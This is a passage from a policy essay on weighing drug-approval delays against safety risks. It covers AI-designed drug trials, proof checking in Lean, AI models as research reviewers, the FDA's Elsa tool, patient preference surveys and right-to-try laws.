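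That is an encouraging difference for a disease in which the lungs normally get worse. But the trial split its 71 patients among several groups, so the comparison between the top dose and placebo included far fewer patients. Lung capacity is also a surrogate endpoint, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer. AJMC reports that the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive, although patients on the highest dose coughed less. Most side effects were mild or moderate, but several patients had liver injuries that needed monitoring, according to Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial*.

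The phase III trial will treat about 320 patients for a year at 47 centres in China, again with a placebo group. Its main results are due in October 2029. If rentosertib works, patients who could have had it on the basis of the phase II results, published in June 2025, will have waited more than four years. But if it is like the typical drug entering phase III, it has a 70% to 75% chance of failing.

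Zasocitinib is much further along and has much stronger evidence. In two phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients with moderate or severe psoriasis had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In September the FDA accepted an application from its maker, Takeda, for priority review. Approval would be a success, but it would provide little evidence about drugs whose targets AI has chosen. Because psoriasis rarely kills people directly, it would also provide little evidence about lives lost to delay.

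Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to optimise a third candidate, its severe asthma antibody GB-0895. Two phase III trials, each planned for 786 people, should have results in late 2028 or early 2029.

Other drugs have failed. IntuitionLabs lists the first three below, and *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the last.

| Drug | Company | What happened |
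|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia | Entered human trials in January 2020, the first AI-designed drug to do so; abandoned in January 2022 |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Missed its targets for effectiveness in April 2023 |
| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Halted in August 2025 after two deaths linked to the treatment |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | A drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial |

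The two deaths from SGR-2921 show why a good computer design can't replace a trial. They happened under close supervision, and the company stopped developing the drug. If doctors had been free to prescribe it based on its design alone, more patients would have taken it before anyone noticed the pattern.

Schrödinger is also best known for physics-based simulation, so anyone who doesn't count zasocitinib as an AI success for that reason should probably not count SGR-2921 as an AI failure.

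### Time saved in discovery

AI has made the early stage of drug discovery faster. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a molecule for development, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. Large drug companies reported in 2026 that they had cut early discovery time by up to half.

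Adding the industry average for the discovery stage to Brown and colleagues' median of 8.3 years from first human trial to approval gives a total of about 11 to 12 years. Halving the discovery stage would save 15 to 24 months, or 12% to 16% of the total. Shortening it to Insilico's 13 months would save 13% to 24%. The true shares are a little lower because this total leaves out the animal tests done before the first human trial.

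Halving discovery time would still bring a typical drug to patients sooner than abolishing FDA review would, because the fifteen months saved is longer than the median review. For a drug as useful as bortezomib, the time saved would add 12,000 to 19,000 life-years, based on the corrected estimate of 9,600 life-years for each year of speed-up.

But patients gain only if the time saved at the start isn't lost later. IQVIA found that total drug development time has recently grown and now matches its peak for the past decade. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares AI drug design to buying a Ferrari and then queuing for a toll booth with one slow attendant. It draws on the venture capitalist Bruce Booth, who believes in AI drug design but expects an abundance of drug candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problems.

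A higher success rate in trials would help more than faster discovery. ProMarket puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at about $2.6 billion, mostly for trials and the failures in them. At a 6% success rate, companies have to start human trials of about 17 drugs to get one that passes all three phases. Doubling the rate to 12% would cut that number to about eight, so companies could get twice as many working drugs from the same trial sites. AI could shorten the queue by supplying better candidates, but the phase II results don't yet show that it does.

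### Biases in the published rates

Companies have a strong reason to announce successes and none to announce failures. They can also decide after the fact which drugs to call AI-discovered. Suppose ten drugs each used AI at some step and four succeed. If companies apply the label to all four successes but only three of the six failures, the published success rate will be 57% instead of 40%. Nimbus is an exception, since it has turned down the label for a drug that looks like a success.

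Counts by outsiders depend on what companies disclose, so they miss any firm that used AI to design a drug and never said so. The people counting often have a commercial interest too. BCG advises drug companies, for example, and IntuitionLabs sells services to them.

The records also lag behind the technology, so they are too pessimistic if newer systems are better. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and the FDA will decide on it in 2027. A phase II result announced today usually concerns a drug designed several years ago with software that has since been replaced. Mathematical results can be checked quickly, so their record is nearly up to date. OpenAI's models went from solving about five of ten set problems in February 2026 to solving hundreds of open ones by October. Drug design may have improved as much in the same period, but it is too early to know.

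Regulators can't safely assume that a new system is better than the old ones, and if they wait for its own phase III record, the system will be obsolete before the record exists. A partial solution is to have companies file each system's predictions before the trials begin, including each drug's estimated chance of passing. Early results would show whether drugs given a 30% chance succeed about 30% of the time. If the predicted rates matched the results, regulators would have some reason to trust the system's next predictions, even if most of its drugs failed.

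### Plausible priors

The table gives rough priors, estimated by judgement from the evidence above, with wider ranges where the evidence is weaker. A drug's prior is its chance of passing all its remaining trials. This chance is lowest for drugs entering human trials, where a mistaken release would also do the most harm. At a prior of about 10%, the optimal threshold in Montazerhodjat and Lo's model is close to the conventional one, even for pancreatic cancer.

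| Output | Plausible prior | How good the evidence is | Loss if someone relies on a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof whose main theorem a computer has checked | Above 99% | Strong, once a person has confirmed that the code states the right theorem | Mathematicians' time |
| Proof in ordinary prose, published by a leading AI company | 90% to 99% | Moderate, because nobody has audited a random sample | Mathematicians' time, including work on papers that depend on it |
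| Research agent's data analysis or literature summary | 80% to 90% | Moderate for Kosmos (83 statements), weak for other agents | Weeks or months of laboratory work |
| Research agent's interpretation | 35% to 75% | Weak (19 statements) | Months of laboratory work, or patients' health if doctors act on it |
| Existing drug picked for a new use, working in cells | 20% to 70% | Very weak (three picks, publicised by the maker) | A failed trial, or side effects if doctors prescribe it untested |
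| AI-designed drug entering phase I | 6% to 11% | Moderate for phase I, weak for phase II, none for phase III | Deaths from side effects or from missing a better treatment |
| AI-designed drug entering phase III | 25% to 30% | Weak, because the figure comes from ordinary drugs | The same, among far more patients if the drug goes on general sale |

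## Trials of faster checking

Making tests faster without losing accuracy reduces the loss from delay without letting more bad products through, so it is worth trying before lowering any standard of proof. So far, such reforms have worked best for mathematical proofs, where delay rarely causes deaths, and have achieved much less in human trials.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In Lean, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true, unless the kernel has a bug. Programmers have written independent kernels to guard against such bugs.

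But the theorem as written may not be the one its author meant. The author may forget, for example, that subtracting one natural number from another in Lean never gives an answer below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Assumptions that contradict each other are worse. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a radiotherapy machine never exceeds the prescribed dose, but mistakenly limits the theorem to prescriptions that are both below 1 unit and above 2 units. No such prescription exists, so the theorem is true of every machine, including a lethal one, and Lean will accept the proof.

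Lean also can't check whether an assumption is true in the real world. For example, it can confirm that a statistical method passes useless drugs only 2.5% of the time if doctors assign patients at random, but a person still has to check whether the doctors did so.

Within those limits, checking has become very fast. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October 2026 and that the company had a Lean version the next day. By comparison, Thomas Hales and colleagues spent about eleven years, until 2014, putting his proof about the densest way to stack balls into a form a computer could check.

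On 26 October OpenAI released another computer-checked proof, showing that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted it the following month, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Experts have to judge which mathematical properties a quantum theory must have to count as well defined. Lean can't check that judgement, or whether human work has been properly credited. The committee objected, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind the proof.

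Proofs in ordinary prose can get a weaker kind of automatic check. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a system that writes proofs with one that reads them and sends back the flaws it finds. The company reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten First Proof problems in the week allowed. This kind of checker can be wrong, so someone still has to read the proofs it passes.

### AI models as reviewers

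Most scientific claims have no equivalent of Lean, so a reviewer has to judge whether an idea is worth testing. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of whether AI models can make such judgements about AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model on a five-point scale, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other.

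Other researchers' scores favoured the proposal the experts preferred in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked it in 60% of pairs, and none of the others did clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, there would have been a roughly 40% to 50% chance of at least one scoring about 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests that it has some real skill. But in November a rerun by Sarah Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), found two newer models near chance and a third below it. Being better at mathematics evidently doesn't by itself make the newest models better at this task.

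Factors unrelated to the proposals' quality caused some of the models' mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* similarly reports that small changes to the test setup could produce very different verdicts on whether an idea was new.

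The human standard is also unreliable. Before discussion, and with no filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. Agreement with experts is only a proxy for whether the research would have succeeded.

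AI does much better when it can see the results of its choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed an experiment, received the results and designed the next one, while a separate AI system wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much to run. These experiments take hours on a computer, so a model can correct a bad guess the same day, whereas in drug research a bad guess may use up a year and a place in a trial.

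A laboratory with more candidates than it can test needs to know whether a system's ranking of its own candidates predicts which ones work. A reader of Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggests checking this by adding two or three lower-ranked candidates whenever the laboratory tests the top-ranked ones. If the lower-ranked candidates succeed just as often over many experiments, the laboratory can ignore the ranking.

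### Checkers that share the author's mistakes

An AI reviewer is least useful when it is the same model as the author or a closely related one. Two models trained on much the same text will share many errors and gaps in knowledge. If a widely cited study is wrong, for example, the author may rely on it and the reviewer may accept the argument because both learned from that study.

Suppose a research agent makes 1,000 statements, of which 200 are false, about the rate that scientists found in Kosmos's reports. A checker that catches 90% of false statements leaves 20. But if half of the false statements come from errors that the agent and the checker share, the checker will pass those 100 and miss 10 of the other 100, leaving 110. Adding a third copy of the model as a second checker would only reduce the 110 to 101.

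A check that uses different evidence avoids this. Searching a database will expose an invented reference no matter which model wrote it, and rerunning an analysis will expose a made-up result. A different company's model may also help, though less so if it was trained on the same papers.

The problem could soon arise in drug review, where companies are using AI to write documents and the FDA is using it to read them. If one model drafts a trial report and leaves out a rare liver injury, a second model that summarises the report for the FDA can't add it back, because it doesn't have the patient's record. Someone has to check the report against the trial data to find the omission.

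### AI inside the FDA

The FDA launched Elsa, a language model for its own staff, on 2 June 2025. Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) reports that its uses would include summarising reports of side effects and writing database code, and that the agency was not training it on drug companies' confidential data. The FDA called its earlier pilot with scientific reviewers "very successful". Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the government would soon use AI to approve drugs "very, very quickly".

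The following month CNN published interviews with six current and former employees. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes. But three people said it invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One told CNN that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", a remark also quoted in The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, acknowledged the problem.

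Another employee complained of losing time because Elsa required extra vigilance. According to Futurism, employees also said that Elsa couldn't access many relevant documents or answer basic questions, such as how often a company had applied for approval. A tool with those limits can help with paperwork but can't do much of a drug review.

These are a handful of anonymous accounts of Elsa's first version, and the FDA has since released newer versions. The agency's own praise is no better as evidence. Bilodeau (2026), *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, cites the clearest measurement, a Bipartisan Policy Center count showing that the FDA's reported AI uses rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. This shows that staff are using AI for more tasks, but not whether they finish reviews sooner or catch more dangers. The FDA could find out by randomly choosing which reviewers get Elsa's help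 on a task, then comparing the hours that reviewers with and without it spend and the errors that a second reviewer finds in their work.

Even a tool good enough to halve the median review would bring a typical drug to patients only about six months sooner.

In December 2025 the FDA announced that it would also use AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own, to support reviews and inspections. Commissioner Marty Makary, Walsh and acting chief information officer Sridhar Mantha were behind the strategy, but all three had left by July 2026. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told Bilodeau's publication that AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy at the agency, said it was unclear who was now in charge of it.

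The FDA has since filled some of the gaps. In September it appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). But in December Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time, and some analysts expect the agency to go without a permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The FDA also appears to have quietly paused Makary's priority vouchers (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

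A staff shortage may matter more than any of this. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, after losing much of its staff the year before, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). If an AI tool's output needs careful checking, an agency with too few reviewers would struggle to use the tool safely.

### Automated laboratories

Companies including Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in laboratories where robots can run experiments day and night. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of these laboratories. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in their success, concedes that they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage.

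Automation reduces the time candidates wait to be tested more than the time each test takes. A laboratory with a hundred incubators can test a hundred candidates at once, but the cells grow no faster. Nor do mice age any faster in experiments where they must grow old before they develop a disease.

Blekhman explains the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from engineering. If a step takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes s times faster, then

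new duration = old duration × (1 − f + f/s)

Reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses might take 5% of a project's time. Making that part 100 times faster would shorten the project by just under 5%.

A hypothetical two-year project might consist of a year waiting for a grant, six months breeding mice and six months of bench work. Robots that did the bench work ten times faster would cut the total to 18.6 months, while a grant decision within a month would cut it to 13 without robots. Blekhman says that grants actually take 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and wants funders to decide within four weeks.

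A San Francisco start-up called Capable says it can produce experimental data on an AI-designed drug, including results from mice, in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its test procedures approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. Other laboratories could copy much of this without any AI. But a one-day test can't detect effects that take longer to appear, so it can't replace longer animal studies or human trials.

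### Live trial data and Operation Trialblazer

After a trial ends, the company usually spends months preparing the results and the FDA spends more months reading them before the next phase begins. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials meant to shorten this delay. *The FDA Hasn't Changed How It Runs Clinical Trials in 60 Years*, an enthusiastic article on the little-known website Live in the Future, describes how they work. An AstraZeneca trial in lymphoma and an Amgen trial in lung cancer send running totals to the agency through a technology company, Paradigm Health. The FDA sees figures such as the rate of side effects and the share of tumours that have responded, while individual patients' records stay with the drug company.

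This could save time without weakening the evidence, as long as nobody treats the early totals as final. If a company tests its results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first success, a useless drug's chance of passing rises from 2.5% to about 7%. Statisticians can correct for this by setting a stricter pass mark at each look. The risk is lower when the FDA uses live totals to spot side effects or discuss the design of the next trial.

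The FDA had planned to choose companies for a larger pilot in August, and both Makary and Walsh had left by then. Success in the first two trials would also be weak evidence that small biotech companies could do the same, since they often lack the computer systems and staff that AstraZeneca and Amgen have.

Companies can save time too. Johnson & Johnson's chief information officer told Reuters that AI had cut the time to draft a trial report from 700–900 hours to about 15 minutes. But five people working full time could do 700 hours of work in under a month, so the drug may not arrive much sooner. The 15 minutes also excludes the time people need to interpret the results and check the draft.

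In mid-2026, the US health department published Operation Trialblazer, a plan to get drugs into human trials sooner. It covers several agencies, including the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, and proposes simpler rules, easier access to trials for patients and better use of data. Under the plan, the FDA launched a pilot on 15 September that pairs drug companies with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

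The FDA's part of this early stage is already short, since a company can normally start its first human trial 30 days after applying unless the agency objects. Most of the time saved must therefore come from the work before the application and from arrangements with hospitals. An earlier start would expose few people to an untested drug, because phase I trials are small. But if more candidates enter phase I and capacity for later trials doesn't grow, the queue will move to phase II.

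Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI trial company QuantHealth, makes a different objection in Bilodeau's *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (2026): faster regulation doesn't help a badly designed trial. QuantHealth sells help with trial design, but the point is sound. If a trial is too small to give a clear answer, the drug's developer may have to run another, which can take years.

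### How much of the wait is dead time

Makary said that 45% of drug development time is "dead time", which companies spend on administration and paperwork. Live in the Future, though sympathetic, points out that the figure has no published method behind it and that some of this time may go to useful quality checks.

The median time from first human trial to approval is 8.3 years, and 45% of that is 3.7 years. The FDA's review takes up less than one of those years, even if all of it counts as dead time, which overstates the delay because reviewers spend that time reading evidence. Companies and hospitals would account for the other 2.8 years or so. One 26-month trial set-up, the median for a publicly funded cancer network, would make up most of that. But a company can prepare its next trial while the current one is running, and may well be faster than a public network.

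Rentosertib's phase III trial will take 37 months from the first dose to the main results, although each patient is treated for only 12. Most of the other 25 months must go on recruitment, with each centre finding one patient every three or four months. The 45% figure for dead time is too low for this trial if recruitment counts, but probably much too high if only paperwork does.

The difference affects which remedies would work. AI can draft forms, but it can't provide a trial with more patients who have a rare lung disease. Trials could reach more of these patients if more hospitals took part, and simpler procedures would make that easier, as they did in the RECOVERY trial.

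| Source of delay | Typical length | Can anyone remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a research grant | 12 to 18 months | Mostly, if funders decide faster |
| Setting up a publicly funded cancer trial | 26 months | Mostly, with shared ethics approval and standard contracts |
| Recruiting patients | About two years for rentosertib's phase III trial | Partly, with more hospitals and simpler procedures |
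| Drafting a trial report | 700 to 900 hours of work | Mostly, but people must check the draft |
| FDA review | 11.7 months | Partly, with more reviewers and earlier sight of the data |
| Growing cells and ageing mice | Weeks to many months | No |
| Watching what happens to patients | 28 days for severe Covid, years for slow diseases | No, unless the regulator accepts a surrogate endpoint |

The reform would be worthwhile even if Makary overestimates the dead time. If only a quarter of the dead time he claims is real, removing it would bring a typical drug to patients about 11 months sooner, saving nearly as much time as abolishing the FDA's review. For a drug as useful as bortezomib, that would save about 9,000 life-years on the corrected estimate.

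## Surveys and ethical arguments about which error is worse

Cutting paperwork from a trial helps patients and hurts almost nobody. Most other ways of getting treatments out sooner save some people by putting others at risk. The calculations so far have counted a life-year lost to delay the same as one lost to a bad product, but many patients don't weigh them equally, and there are moral arguments for considering either loss worse.

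### How a discrete-choice experiment works

A discrete-choice experiment shows people pairs of imaginary treatments and asks them to pick one from each pair. Forrest, Lagarde and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences for speed of access versus certainty of the survival benefit*, ran one with 870 US adults who had had cancer or had a relative or close friend with it. Respondents imagined having an incurable cancer and made 12 choices like this one:

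| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Slows the cancer's growth by | 3 months | 3 months |
| Evidence that slower growth means living 1 to 5 months longer | None | Strong |
| Available | Now | In a year |

Researchers can use a statistical model to estimate a score for each feature from thousands of answers. If strong evidence raised a drug's score by two points and each year of waiting lowered it by one, people would wait up to two years for strong evidence.

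On average, respondents would wait 21.7 months for strong evidence instead of none. Measuring survival takes only about 11 months longer than measuring tumour growth, so Forrest and colleagues conclude that the FDA may underestimate patients' willingness to wait. But respondents who started with "some evidence" would wait only 5.3 months for strong evidence. The two results therefore support waiting for survival data when the surrogate endpoint is poor, and approving early when it is fairly good.

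The experiment also excluded every choice in which the wait was longer than the patient's life expectancy, because its designers considered such choices nonsensical. This left out the hardest case, patients who would die because of the delay, such as someone with six months to live and a year to wait.

### Patients' answers in the decision model

In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (2023), Chaudhuri, Adamson, Lo and colleagues used a survey of this kind in a version of Montazerhodjat and Lo's model. They based the harm of each error on the choices of heart-failure patients instead of on disease statistics.

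If it works, the hypothetical device in the survey gives patients an extra year of life, with marked limits on physical activity. Whether or not it works, it raises the risk of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the risk of complications by 10 points. Based on the patients' answers, a false approval would be 3.5 times as bad as a false rejection, partly because even a working device carries those risks, so its net benefit is modest.

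With a 50% prior and 600 patients per arm, the optimal significance level was 3.2%, and the power was 83.2%. That is slightly more lenient than the usual 2.5%, which would be optimal in this trial only if a false approval were about 4.7 times as bad as a false rejection. The table also includes results for a lower prior, newly calculated from the published results.

| Patients | Optimal size, 50% prior | Optimal size, 25% prior |
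|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Risk-tolerant group | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| Risk-averse group | Reject without a trial | Reject without a trial |

The risk-averse patients would not want the device even if it worked. For the average patient, the conventional 2.5% standard is optimal at a prior of about 43%, so the finding that this standard is too strict depends on a fairly optimistic guess about the device. The difference between the two groups holds at either prior.

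In the published figures, patients treated an extra percentage point of risk of dying from the device as equivalent to losing two months of the extra year. For someone who would otherwise live five years, a 1% chance of dying now shortens life by about 18 days on average. Such a patient would therefore be counting life lost to the device about three times as heavily as life gained from it.

That is some evidence against equal weights, but the extra months would come later and in poor health, which is a good reason to value them less. In surveys, people also tend to overreact to small risks. Six device makers and the FDA paid for the study. Companies had made only limited use of the method by 2022, according to *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* (Rincon-Gonzalez, Selig and colleagues, 2022).

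### Different illnesses, different risks

Multiple system atrophy is a fast-moving, fatal brain disease with no effective treatment. Parkinson's disease looks similar at first, but patients can live with it for decades. *Risk willingness in multiple system atrophy and Parkinson’s disease understanding patient preferences* (Bernhardt, Oeller and colleagues, 2024) asked 49 people with multiple system atrophy and 38 with Parkinson's about a treatment that would either cure them or kill them suddenly. The median patient with multiple system atrophy would accept a 1% risk of death, compared with 0.055% for the median Parkinson's patient.

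With so few patients, chance could explain that gap. The spread within each group is more striking. A quarter of the patients with multiple system atrophy would accept a risk of 25% or more, while another quarter would accept no more than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The researchers had expected people with a fatal disease to accept much higher risks, but many did not, so a regulator can't infer from a diagnosis alone that a patient would accept a high risk.

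A Canadian experiment found a clearer difference between illnesses. Mickle, Simbulan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Preferences for Clinical Trial Endpoints in Early-Stage Cancer*, asked 103 people treated for early cancer to choose between a standard treatment and a new one whose effect on survival was unknown, and varied the standard treatment's five-year survival rate. Each 25-point fall in that rate multiplied the odds of choosing the new treatment by 6.5 among people with stomach, liver and other digestive cancers, by 4.0 among those with lung cancer and by 2.1 among those with breast cancer. Several authors work for AstraZeneca, which sells cancer drugs and would gain from earlier approval.

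Interviews with 30 women with breast cancer gave similar results. Craven (2026), in *Study: Patients favor accelerated approval for oncology drugs without alternatives*, reports that the women accepted uncertainty mainly when there was no other treatment. Many thought better access to trials would help more than faster approval.

### What the surveys miss

Surveys that describe a treatment as a list of features leave out hope. Some patients value having something left to try, apart from any extra months it brings, and the women Craven describes preferred an uncertain drug to none. But hope can also mislead patients, and older studies found that people whose cancer had spread often believed their treatment might cure them. A survey that states the odds plainly shows what well-informed patients would choose, which may differ from what frightened patients choose after hearing a sales pitch.

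Some respondents don't understand the questions. Forrest and colleagues repeated one choice as a check, and only 75% of people gave the same answer both times. That result would fit a sample in which half the people were guessing, since guessers would repeat their answer half the time. Some people who changed their answer may instead have found the two drugs about equally good.

Most of the people who answer these surveys are also not the ones at risk. Only 21% of Forrest's respondents had had cancer. Those respondents would wait about as long as the rest, but their average is uncertain, with a plausible range of 9 to 37 months. In the heart-failure survey, the risk-tolerant group included more people who already had a device, but the survey could only include patients who had survived the procedure. Rincon-Gonzalez and colleagues report that people with a confirmed diagnosis of heart failure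 answered much like people who only said they had it, so false claims of illness may be a smaller problem than the absence of the sickest patients.

### Killing and letting die

Even a perfect survey would show only what people want for themselves. A regulator has to weigh one person's death against another's, and the moral case for caution goes like this:

1. Causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.
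2. A regulator who approves a lethal drug causes deaths, while one who delays a good drug only fails to prevent them.
3. So a death from a false approval should count for more than a death from delay.

Most people accept the first premise in ordinary life. They think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to fail to pull one out.

The second premise is much weaker, because approving a drug and withholding approval both change what other people are allowed to do. Until the FDA approves a drug, it forbids the company to sell it, like a guard who stops a bystander from throwing a rope to a drowning man because nobody has tested the rope. If the rope would have held, the guard has done something worse than fail to help. Approving a drug isn't much like pushing someone into the water, since a company makes the drug, a doctor prescribes it and a patient chooses to take it.

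The guard's best defence is that people keep bringing untested ropes and most of the ropes snap, so a rule against using them may save more people than it leaves to drown. This is a good defence, but it counts deaths on both sides, so it no longer depends on the first premise.

The extra weight given to deaths a drug causes strongly affects whether it should be released. If all deaths count equally, the made-up lung drug is worth releasing when it has at least a 17% chance of working. If each death the drug causes counts as three, the required chance rises to 38%. If it counts as ten, the required chance is 67%. A typical drug entering phase III, with a 25% chance of working, would meet the requirement only if the weights are nearly equal.

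Whether forbidding a drug wrongs a patient also depends on whether the patient was entitled to take it.

### Seliger's case for terminal patients

Jake Seliger was diagnosed with tongue cancer in October 2022. It came back in April 2023, and surgeons removed his whole tongue the next month. An experimental drug called MCLA-158, which he later got through a trial, halted his tumours for a time. In *Terminal Patients Need Better Access to Drugs and Clinical Trial Information*, Seliger and Bess Stillman, now his widow, argue that he should have had the drug before the surgery. Seliger died before their daughter was born in October 2024.

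They start from the premises that competent adults may take risks with their own lives, that dying patients have little to lose, and that these patients can understand the risks. They conclude that, after the first safety studies, companies should be able to sell drugs for fatal diseases to patients who can't join a trial and whom standard treatment is unlikely to help. Doctors would have to report what happened to these patients.

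The second premise is too general. A bad drug can take away a dying person's last good months or use up a family's savings. Bernhardt's patients disagreed about how much they had to lose, but that is also a reason to let each patient decide.

A better objection is that the example doesn't match the proposal. MCLA-158 already had impressive results in patients, and the FDA had named it a breakthrough therapy. The proposal would cover any drug for a fatal disease that had passed its first safety studies, and most of those drugs later fail. Seliger's experience, like the bortezomib figures, supports access after promising phase II results much more strongly than it supports sales right after phase I.

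Part of Stillman's delay had nothing to do with standards of proof. When he asked ten doctors to search the government's trial register for him, each sent back their top five trials, and no trial appeared on more than one list. The couple also proposed a searchable register and video appointments across state lines, which would get patients into trials sooner without weakening the evidence.

Critics also doubt that frightened people can judge such risks. Pearce replies that the same doubt would bar them from refusing treatment or entering a hospice, both of which the law allows. The reply is fair on competence, but the seller of an unproven drug has a reason to make it sound better than it is, while nobody profits when a patient refuses treatment.

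### Right-to-try laws

The United States has had a version of Seliger's idea in federal law since 2018. Patients with life-threatening diseases can take an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission if they have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, the drug must have completed phase I and still be in active development.

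Hardly anyone seems to use the Right to Try law. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. The agency doesn't publish the number of patients. President Trump says the law has saved thousands of lives, but FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that the White House offered no evidence when asked for it.

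One reason is that patients already had another route, called expanded access, in which the FDA reviews each request. From 2019 to 2023 the agency approved 17,806 of 17,964 requests for single patients, or 99%. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the agency to refuse. Neither route obliges a company to supply its drug, and a company that wants FDA approval has little reason to bypass the agency.

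This weakens the claim that the FDA keeps dying patients from getting experimental drugs, but doesn't refute it. The 99% figure excludes patients whom the drug's maker turned down, and companies might agree more often if they could charge a market price. That is why Seliger and Stillman want a provisional market instead of another right-to-try law.

Doctors have also learned very little from the law. According to the FDA's summary, patients' outcomes played no part in the review of any of the 21 drugs, and the law restricts how the agency can use those outcomes. Companies may like that protection, but it means that nobody else benefits from the risk a patient takes.

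Some politicians want to expand access to experimental drugs further. Montana opened its own route in July 2026, and MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval in September. *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would extend the federal law to treatments made for one person, including for diseases that are severely disabling but not fatal.

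### Where consent runs out

Consent has to be informed, but after phase I there is often little information to give. A defender can answer that people may accept a gamble as long as they know its odds are unknown. A doctor could honestly tell a patient that about 6 in 100 drugs at this stage go on to pass their trials. Pearce would add independent advice and immediate publication of all trial data. This would make it hard for a company to hide bad results, but patients would still lack any results that nobody has collected.

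Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so a patient can't accept a risk on behalf of neighbours who might catch an engineered virus. Children are a harder case. *We saved our daughter overseas* (Riley, 2026) describes taking a child to another continent for treatment. Parents often make such decisions, but a right to risk one's own life doesn't include a right to risk a child's, so the argument has to rest on the child's chances instead.

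Early access can also harm later patients, because few people will join a trial of a drug they can already buy, and without the trial nobody finds out whether it works. Seliger and Stillman partly answer this objection. Their market would serve only people who can't get into a trial, and only about 6% of US cancer patients take part in one.

How much this matters depends on how far recruitment slows. Suppose the lung drug has a 25% chance of working and a trial would take two years. Selling it during the trial and withdrawing it if it fails would save 200 more lives on average than waiting. But each extra year the trial takes would add 150 deaths on average, because a useless drug would stay on sale longer. If early sales slow the trial by more than 16 months, they would lead to more deaths on average than waiting.

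A regulator could protect the trial by keeping the drug off the market until enough people have joined. This would deny some patients a choice in order to produce knowledge for others. In 1969 the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that society should never sacrifice the welfare of research participants for the collective good. Pearce treats Jonas as an opponent of faster access, but on this point his principle seems to support the patient who wants the drug now.

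### Visible victims and public trust

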